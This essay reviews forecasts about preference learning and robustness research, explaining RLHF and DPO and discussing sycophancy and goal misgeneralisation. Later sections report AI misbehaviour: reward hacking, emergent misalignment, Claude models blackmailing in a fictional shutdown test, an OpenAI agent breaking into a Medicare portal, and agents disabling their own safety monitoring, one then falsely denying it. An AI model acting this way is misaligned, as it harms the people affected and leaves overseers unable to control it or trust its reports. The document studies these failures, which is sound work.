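Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming companies launch a system as soon as it reaches a fixed threshold of reliability. Critch said this was "more or less" his assumption, because he thought reliability mattered so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. On that assumption, extra research on robustness makes companies launch sooner but doesn't make the launched product more reliable. Critch added that he was not telling people to fear such research, only saying that it did little direct good.

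Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities against one another. In his example, a company launches a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a certain threshold, so a gain in reliability lets the company launch a slower system.

These invented numbers show how the two rules differ. Suppose a system's reliability starts at 6 points and the company launches it when reliability reaches 9. If reliability improves by 1 point a year, the company launches after three years. If researchers double that rate, the company launches after a year and a half, and the system's reliability at launch is still 9 points.

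Now suppose that the company follows Christiano's rule. Reliability starts at 6, speed starts at 2, and the company launches when they add up to 12. If r is the yearly gain in reliability and speed improves by 1 point a year, the launch comes at the time t when:

(6 + rt) + (2 + t) = 12

t = 4 / (r + 1)

| Launch rule | Yearly gain in reliability | Years to launch | Reliability at launch | Speed at launch |
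|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 | 3 | 9 | Not counted |
| Fixed threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 9 | Not counted |
| Sum of qualities | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Sum of qualities | 2 | 1.33 | 8.67 | 3.33 |

Under the sum rule, faster research brings the launch forward by eight months and makes the launched system two-thirds of a point more reliable. Research can therefore hasten deployment, as Critch feared, and also improve what companies deploy. If speed stopped improving, all four missing points would have to come from reliability, however fast it grew, and extra research would change only the launch date. So Critch's assumption fits best when reliability is the only thing delaying a launch. It fits AI since 2020 poorly, because companies have also competed on what their systems can do and what they cost.

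Neither rule determines whether the earlier launch is worth it. In the example, society gains one point of reliability for each year of preparation it loses. Someone who thinks treaties are the main thing missing would refuse that trade, while someone who mostly fears misaligned systems might gladly accept it.

Companies may also launch before their systems are safe, as in Krueger's "ditch of danger". Suppose that systems become trustworthy only at 12 points, another invented number, while companies still launch at 9. The public then lives with untrustworthy systems for three years if reliability grows by 1 point a year, but for a year and a half if it grows by 2. So even under Critch's rule, faster research could halve the dangerous period, provided that the faster progress continues after the launch and that more powerful systems don't need a higher standard.

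Christiano later pointed out that the production web is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold, because the companies in it choose less aligned systems to get more capable ones. Critch replied that there is a threshold but it is too low. Companies would wait until a system was reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, which might be far less reliable than human survival requires. They left the question open, and Critch noted that confidentiality agreements covered much of the relevant information about companies' plans.

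In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) returned to the question of whether this work brings powerful AI sooner. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs, and he had worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that this work, together with his part in OpenAI's early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He compared holding back such methods to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resent them. He argued that if AI remains awkward to use, people will underestimate it for longer, and the change will be more abrupt when they find out. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind. However, he did not think every improvement to RLHF was good,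 and he wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure.

That condition is compatible with the warning about misuse in Critch's *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). They disagreed about how often alignment research would meet the condition.

### The cruxes

Four questions account for most of the disagreement.

- Would companies do enough of this work for their own reasons? Critch expected them to. Nisan and Christiano expected them to stop once customers were satisfied, which could be well short of safe. Serious failures that persist in widely sold systems would count against Critch.
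- Is faster deployment harmful on balance? It leaves less time for treaties, but it may also show people what AI can do and give researchers better systems to study. The answer depends partly on whether governments use the time they have.
- Does more of the danger come from single systems that do what nobody wants, or from many obedient systems interacting? Incidents can show which kind of failure happens more often today. They are a weaker guide to which kind could cause extinction.
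- Does technical research make rules possible? Shah and Nisan accepted Critch's theory and used it to defend alignment. Koen Holtman doubted that rules for AI companies were waiting for research at all, and Filan doubted that the rules people demanded would reliably be good ones. If Holtman was right, accountability and fairness lose much of their claim to high scores, and preference learning loses one of the best arguments for raising its own.

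## Preference learning: did industry adopt it unaided, and did it speed deployment?

Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers "just well enough" to make products and advertisements that appealed to them. He thought its neglect score would fall from 1 to 0 by 2030, since the advertising industry needed it anyway.

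Critch was right that companies would adopt preference learning, and the field grew rapidly within about two years. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained to hold a conversation partly by using people's judgements of its answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), soon became a standard part of post-training. Critch's explanation for the adoption is more doubtful, because the people who first made preference learning work on large neural networks were mostly worried about AI safety, and advertising had little to do with it.

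### From comparisons to rewards

Some tasks are much easier to judge than to specify. For example, it is hard to write a formula that gives a high score to a good backflip and a low one to everything else. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. People usually answered within five seconds, and the robot learned from about an hour of their time.

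To turn such choices into numbers, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. It assumes that each clip, or each answer from a chatbot, has a hidden score called its reward. The chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred) = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

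With a gap of 1, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%.

| Reward gap between A and B | Chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Chess ratings work on the same principle: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every reward changes nothing. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people therefore don't have to give consistent absolute ratings. One person can rate an answer seven and another can rate it five, as long as they would choose the same answer.

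Nobody can observe the rewards directly, so engineers train a second neural network, the reward model, to estimate them. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. For each recorded choice, engineers calculate a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the option the person chose. Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, which gives A a probability of 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss.

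The reward model can then take the place of the human judge. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and with enough training a language model will find answers that score well for bad reasons. To limit this, engineers subtract a penalty when the language model drifts from its starting point:

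reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

Here β scales the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer a hundred times more likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lets engineers fit a language model to people's choices without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. With the penalty above, perfect reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), so the reward gap must equal β times the logarithm of that factor. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula eliminates the rewards. DPO loosely fits Critch's prediction that preference learning would soon adapt to whatever replaced reinforcement learning.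 *InstructionCP* (2024) describes a later variant that needs only a verdict of desirable or undesirable on each answer, so people don't have to compare answers.

Developers have also replaced many of the human judges with language models, which compare answers faster and more cheaply. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists this AI-generated feedback as one of three main developments in RLHF. People still influence the result, but less directly, through the instructions they give the judging model and the data they used to train it.

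### From backflips to ChatGPT

Preference learning predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues, writing that year, listed work on learning from human ratings and rankings going back to 2011, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers by Akrour and colleagues. They used it on a larger scale. Because people judged short clips instead of whole performances, the researchers could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team for less than ten times the human effort. On Atari games and simulated robots, their systems needed human feedback on less than 1% of the systems' behavior.

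OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text, at first for summaries. The decisive paper was *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages. This is a different skill from doing what a user asks, and GPT-3 often made things up or ignored instructions. They called the retrained models InstructGPT.

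OpenAI selected about 40 contractors to do the labelling, using a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. They wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so each comparison took little work to collect. But pairs from the same ranking are closely related, and when the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs for one prompt at once solved this. In the last stage, OpenAI trained the model on 31,000 prompts from customers, using reinforcement learning with the drift penalty and no human labels.

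The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, and with 70% accuracy for labellers whose choices were not in its training data. It therefore predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have. Social choice addresses the separate question of whose preferences should count.

Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time over GPT-3 and 73% of the time over a model that had only imitated human-written answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which converts win rates into differences in reward, the 73% figure means that learning from comparisons added about one point of reward beyond imitation.

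InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 on some measures but not others. When a task required the model to use only the text in front of it, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when a prompt asked it to be respectful, but it did not clearly improve on two standard tests of social bias. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. Labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues left for later work the question of when a model should refuse a request.

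### Who did the early work, and why

Christiano and colleagues gave a safety reason for their 2017 experiments. A robot with a badly chosen reward may maximise it without doing what anyone wanted, and they linked this problem to then-recent concerns that AI systems could pursue goals at odds with human values. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both papers.

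In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says he first wrote about the idea in 2015. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could be done so that researchers could move on to harder versions, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to check alone. His colleague Geoffrey Irving had a similar aim and pushed the team towards language models. By Christiano's account, the team had the method nearly ready for products before another group at OpenAI put it into production.

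So the early work doesn't look much like the advertising industry's. But these safety researchers worked for AI companies and used the companies' computers, so it is hard to say whether industry had help, or whether a company unconcerned about human extinction would have done the same work.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments that the delay before ChatGPT was evidence against the view that industry would have developed RLHF unaided. GPT-3 had been available for a long time, and he knew of no other lab focused on making AI more capable that had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which consisted largely of people who had left OpenAI. Christiano had no doubt that somebody would have. He thought other companies hadn't bothered because RLHF made little commercial difference until the underlying models improved. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose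 team he believed had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too. Neither could name a company that had developed the method independently of the safety researchers, which would have settled the matter.

The evidence is much better for the period after the method had proved itself. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), an academic paper on a technical refinement, used 179,000 prompts from six public datasets and an existing reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs. Nobody needed to encourage the field by then. Critch's claim that industry would pursue preference learning unaided holds well for the years after ChatGPT but poorly for the years before it. Safety researchers probably changed when companies got the method but had little effect on whether they got it.

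One commenter argued that the safety researchers' work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm, because it gave them a more profitable technology they wouldn't otherwise have developed. Christiano answered that most research matters by making something happen sooner or differently, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the net effect negative. Both points are right, but they meant he also had to consider how much sooner companies developed RLHF because of the work.

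### How much sooner?

UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's success had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF, because he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

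Christiano disagreed about the cause of ChatGPT's success. He pointed out that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that most people had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had very similar success.

OpenAI made text-davinci-003 with RLHF and the earlier text-davinci-002 without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so the two models allow a rough comparison. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest difference. But another commenter explained that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it had already benefited from people's preferences. The gap between the models therefore reflects what reinforcement learning added and understates the value of preference data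 as a whole. The models may also have started from different training data.

Habryka drew a more dramatic comparison with the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its search engine Bing in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained the chatbot, called Sydney, without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others suspected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it kept repeating itself in a way that earlier models trained without reinforcement learning did not. The case is suggestive at best, because Gwern's account of the training was a guess.

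Critch assumed that companies launch a product once it reaches a fixed threshold of reliability. Under that assumption, Microsoft would have held its chatbot back until it was reliable enough. Instead, Microsoft launched early and the public got a worse product. One such case doesn't refute the assumption, but we would expect it if companies weigh reliability against speed and fear of competitors, as Christiano had argued.

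Habryka and Christiano's estimates in weeks were closer than the tone of their discussion suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment. He worried more about the number of companies in the race, which he expected to make regulation harder.

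These are guesses by two well-informed people, untested by any experiment. If they are roughly right, the direct harm was small by Critch's own standard, since countries rarely negotiate a treaty in 16 weeks. The harm could have been much larger if Habryka's worry about the race was right, because competition between giant companies affects every later decision about when to launch.

It is also hard to separate what made chatbots saleable from what made them safer. Habryka himself observed that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things. Another commenter guessed that RLHF did less to improve good answers than to prevent terrible ones, and that fear of terrible answers had kept companies from launching. On that view, preference training both sped up deployment, as Critch said, and made the deployed systems better behaved, as Christiano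 said. But the improvements measured so far are fewer invented facts, less toxic language and more helpful answers, which are little evidence of whether RLHF would restrain a system capable of causing human extinction. They are a reason to raise Critch's score of 1 somewhat, but not to 8.

### Answers that a computer can check

Since 2024, developers have relied much more on training that doesn't involve preferences. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can give the model a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a coding task, the program can run tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how far reinforcement learning on such rewards could improve reasoning in mathematics and programming.

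A model may still be able to exploit a checker, even though the checker has no preferences to appeal to. For example, a model might pass a programming test by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes attempts to reduce it with reward models that score each step of the reasoning, so that a model gains less from reaching the right answer through bad reasoning.

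Leading companies rarely publish how they divide training between checkable answers and preferences, so outsiders cannot quantify the change. Researchers still use RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey from April 2026, called it a central framework for aligning language models and treated checkable rewards as one of its recent extensions. *Shrinking the Variance* reported three experiments with right-or-wrong rewards and a fourth with preferences, which it described as another important setting for post-training.

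The two methods suit different work. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a condolence letter is tactful. In the InstructGPT data from 2022, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. People now give AI systems far more programming to do, but a large share of their requests still has no correct answer to check against.

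This change weakens the argument that preference learning speeds up deployment, because much of what has made AI systems worth buying since 2024 came from training that doesn't need data on human preferences. If safety researchers had not worked on RLHF, companies would still have had a strong reason to develop it.

### Flattery and other failures

Preference training goes wrong when a model gets better at scoring well on the reward model than at producing what people want, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an early OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive-sounding text and ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt. The penalty for drifting from the original model exists to prevent this. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training was another partial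 remedy, because people could mark down the tricks the system had learned.

New human feedback doesn't help if people like the wrong answers. Training a model on approval naturally leads to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because most people enjoy being agreed with.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admitted that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that this could endanger their mental health.

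The cause was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to the company's explanation, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quoted, the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal but loses by 2 points on users' thumbs. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer's lead is:

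(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

A moderate change in the weights can reverse the model's behaviour. The honest answer leads by 0.4 points with a weight of 0.2, but trails by 0.2 points with a weight of 0.4. If β is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 55 at the lower weight, and the odds of the flattering answer by about 7 at the higher one.

OpenAI had some warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Users liked the new version, and OpenAI launched it.

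This is very close to what Critch predicted in 2020. A company learned what its customers would enjoy in the short term, built it, and let that evidence outweigh its testers' doubts. It also supports his critics, who expected commercial incentives to take companies no further than customer satisfaction. However, OpenAI reversed the update within days because people complained, which they did because the flattery was blatant. A milder version might have raised users' ratings for months without anyone objecting.

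OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported that a version from before the release of GPT-4.5, and so before the April update, already asked for honest feedback instead of praise. OpenAI's training still produced a model that flattered users.

OpenAI has since used its own tests to measure how often its models follow the Spec. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but there was no obvious further progress with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 87%.

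In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) highlighted a passage warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. The model should consider how users might react if they had more information or time to think, but it should not act on its own guess about what they would eventually decide. It can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it must leave the decision to them.

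That is a much harder target than InstructGPT's. A labeller's choice between two answers records which one looks better at that moment, not what the labeller would think a month later or whether the advice worked. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it has been exploring new training methods.

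The GPT-4o update makes the interpolated neglect score of 0.5 for 2025 look too low. Hundreds of researchers may be working on preference learning, but one of the richest AI companies could not reliably train its main product to stop flattering people. The need has also grown, because a model that acts for its user can do more damage if it misunderstands what the user wants than one that only answers questions. A score of 0 by 2030 is still possible, but it would require methods that learn what people want on reflection. The comparisons behind RLHF don't measure that.

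### Shah's forecast about passing as human

In the comments on Critch's post, Rohin Shah predicted that within the decade language systems would "almost never deceive people into thinking they are human". The forecast runs until 2030, and nobody has a good count of how often such deception happens across all uses of these systems.

Events have roughly followed his outline for the assistants that large companies sell under their own names. Developers describe the behaviour they want, including honesty, train for it and test the result. Public pressure plays a part as well as customers' wishes. For example, one of the goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. But "almost never" is still a demanding standard, even for these assistants. A model with 87% compliance fell short in about one test in eight. Those tests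 cover the whole Spec, so the model's record on this one behaviour could be much better or worse.

For language systems in general, the forecast already looks wrong. Preference training makes a model good at following instructions, including instructions to pretend to be a person. Fraudsters use language models to write to their victims under false names, and anyone with an openly available model can retrain it to deny being a machine. Shah's method works when the developer wants the system to be honest or has to answer to somebody who does. A fraudster's chatbot that passes for human is doing what its user wants, so better preference learning would only make it more convincing.

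## Robustness: did commercial incentives make AI systems reliable in new situations?

Critch rated out-of-distribution robustness (keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions) 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, partly because he expected companies to use the results to deploy AI sooner. He forecast that commercial pressure would lower its neglect score from 3 to 1 by 2030. He also complained that researchers in the field seldom thought about how society works, which he believed left them collectively blind to the consequences of what they were helping to build. He admired one exception, a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, which had eight citations at the time.

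Critch was right about the kind of reliability that customers notice. AI systems now handle unfamiliar material far better than they did in 2020. But his critics worried most that a capable system would stop behaving well when its circumstances changed, and companies still can't guarantee that it won't.

### Unfamiliar images

A neural network learns from examples, and its makers hope that later inputs will resemble them. When the inputs differ, researchers call the difference *distribution shift*. It can happen between training and testing, between testing and use, or when a company moves a system from a controlled setting to an uncontrolled one.

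In 2020 much of the research was about image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Some researchers measured how far accuracy fell on blurred, drawn or oddly posed pictures. Others tried to detect unfamiliar pictures so that the system could refer them to a person. The simplest detector, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the classifier's own confidence. For example, a network trained only on cats, dogs and horses might assign 97% to "dog" for a photo of a dog, but divide its confidence 45%, 35% and 20% between the three categories for a photo of a lorry. If engineers set the limit at 70%, the system accepts the dog and flags the lorry. However, networks often assign very high confidence to pictures unlike any in their training data.

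OpenAI showed in 2021 how quickly the accuracy problem could shrink. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues described CLIP, a model they trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard test, although only the older network had trained on ImageNet's own labelled pictures. On photos of household objects at strange angles, the older network fell to 32.6% while CLIP scored 72.3%. On sketches, the older network scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%.

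CLIP's advantage came from broad training data rather than a special robustness method. This supports Critch's forecast that industry would make progress without encouragement. But it is some evidence against his claim that robustness research would speed up deployment, because companies got much of this reliability from larger and more varied datasets, which they wanted anyway.

Language models then changed what counts as a new situation. They are trained on a large part of the internet, so most of what people ask them resembles something in their training data. For an agent, a model that acts by browsing websites, running programs or sending messages, an unfamiliar situation may involve new tools, new permissions or nobody watching. Engineers still care whether the agent understands its situation, but they also have to worry about how it will act when it does.

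### Running past the coin

A system in a new setting can stop performing well, like a delivery robot that has never seen snow and stops in the road. It can also remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, like a robot that crosses the snow easily and delivers the parcel to the wrong house. Researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralisation* when the system learned its goal from correct feedback.

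In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch, Krueger and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

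Training couldn't prevent this because seeking the coin and heading right earned the same reward. Suppose the agent plays 1,000 levels and earns 10 points for each coin. An agent that seeks coins earns 10,000 points. An agent that heads for the right-hand end also earns 10,000, because it runs into the coin on the way. Every reward is correct, but training has no basis for favoring either agent. If the coin is somewhere else in 20 of the levels and the agent heading right misses it every time, that agent earns 9,800 points, and training can start to correct it. In the real experiment, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

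That remedy works if designers know which two goals they have confused, as they could in CoinRun, where the coin was visible. But nobody can list all the goals that would fit a language model's training equally well.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found similar behaviour in language models. The researchers showed a model examples of sums with unknown quantities, in which the assistant asked the user for the missing values before answering. When they then gave it a sum with nothing missing, the model still asked needless questions, including one about the value of a number already given. It had learned to ask questions before answering, which fitted the examples as well as the intended rule of asking only for missing values.

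### Narrow lessons that spread

Training can also carry over to situations where it shouldn't. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including remarks that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions.

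In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but the users in the training data said they needed it for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would hand over bad code without telling the user.

OpenAI researchers later found patterns of internal activity, which they called "misaligned persona" features, that became more active in models with this problem. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened one of these patterns and decreased when they weakened it. A small amount of further training, even on data unrelated to the original bad examples, could reverse the damage. This is encouraging for developers who know that something has gone wrong, but it also shows that a model's general behaviour is only loosely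 tied to any particular set of training examples.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. As in CoinRun, the examples were consistent with more than one lesson, and the documents determined which one the model learned.

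In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind found that deleting bad examples before training often worked surprisingly badly. They tried to remove three unwanted traits from a version of Gemini, which were negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Confusion and blackmail came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts did not. The researchers could not tell which examples carried the trait.

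### Which alignment training carries over

The most detailed evidence on how to do better comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In the test, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

The researchers considered whether other parts of Claude 4's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the cause was mostly a gap in its harmlessness training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, which was enough for a chatbot but not for an agent with access to somebody's email. The field had studied this kind of distribution shift with images. The researchers think that where the training didn't cover a situation, the model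 treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
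|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads. The top three rows are the most surprising. Thousands of examples of an AI doing the right thing in nearly the same situation barely helped, but examples that included good reasons helped a great deal. The advice data worked as well as the largest set while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the person in those conversations faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the advice data also mattered. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit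 Anthropic's written principles, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

A low rate of misbehavior on a test is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere if its training resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitations of the blackmail test scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues called such training risky because it hides the symptom without doing much about the cause. Models trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated audit.

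Training on material that contained no dilemmas like those in the tests also gave good results. In one experiment, documents about Claude's principles, combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding tool descriptions to ordinary conversations helped, although the model didn't need the tools.

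Automated research has also produced some fixes that work in new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten measured problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, the problems already had known tests, and companies can't test for failures they haven't thought of.

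Seven months after "Teaching Claude Why", another team at the same company was much less positive. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method, showing the model good behaviour, generalized poorly. Their successes came from experiments on older and mostly smaller models with three main tests, and they did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Lindsey was judging the whole effort after a year in which Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions. His account is the better guide to the companies' progress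 so far, but the experiments show that improvement is possible, sometimes with few resources.

Milder failures are easy to miss. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the emergent misalignment paper, Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. It did not do this for users considering an investment in Google or OpenAI. A user who asked only once would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

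### Agents that overstepped in 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone at the company had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public material from the Medicare portal. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

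The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as believing that no personal information had been accessed. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to* (Kobie, 2026) reported that he was angrier about the delay. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The agency took another day and a half to notice the email.

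The agent found a weakness in an unfamiliar government system that its owners apparently hadn't known about, so it is hard to describe this as a loss of competence. Its goal was not exactly wrong either, since it was looking for the data it had been asked for. But it lacked a limit that any human researcher would have taken for granted. In training, getting the answer and staying within the rules may have nearly always gone together, like the coin and the end of the level, but nobody has published evidence that this was the cause.

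OpenAI's other cases look similar from outside. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

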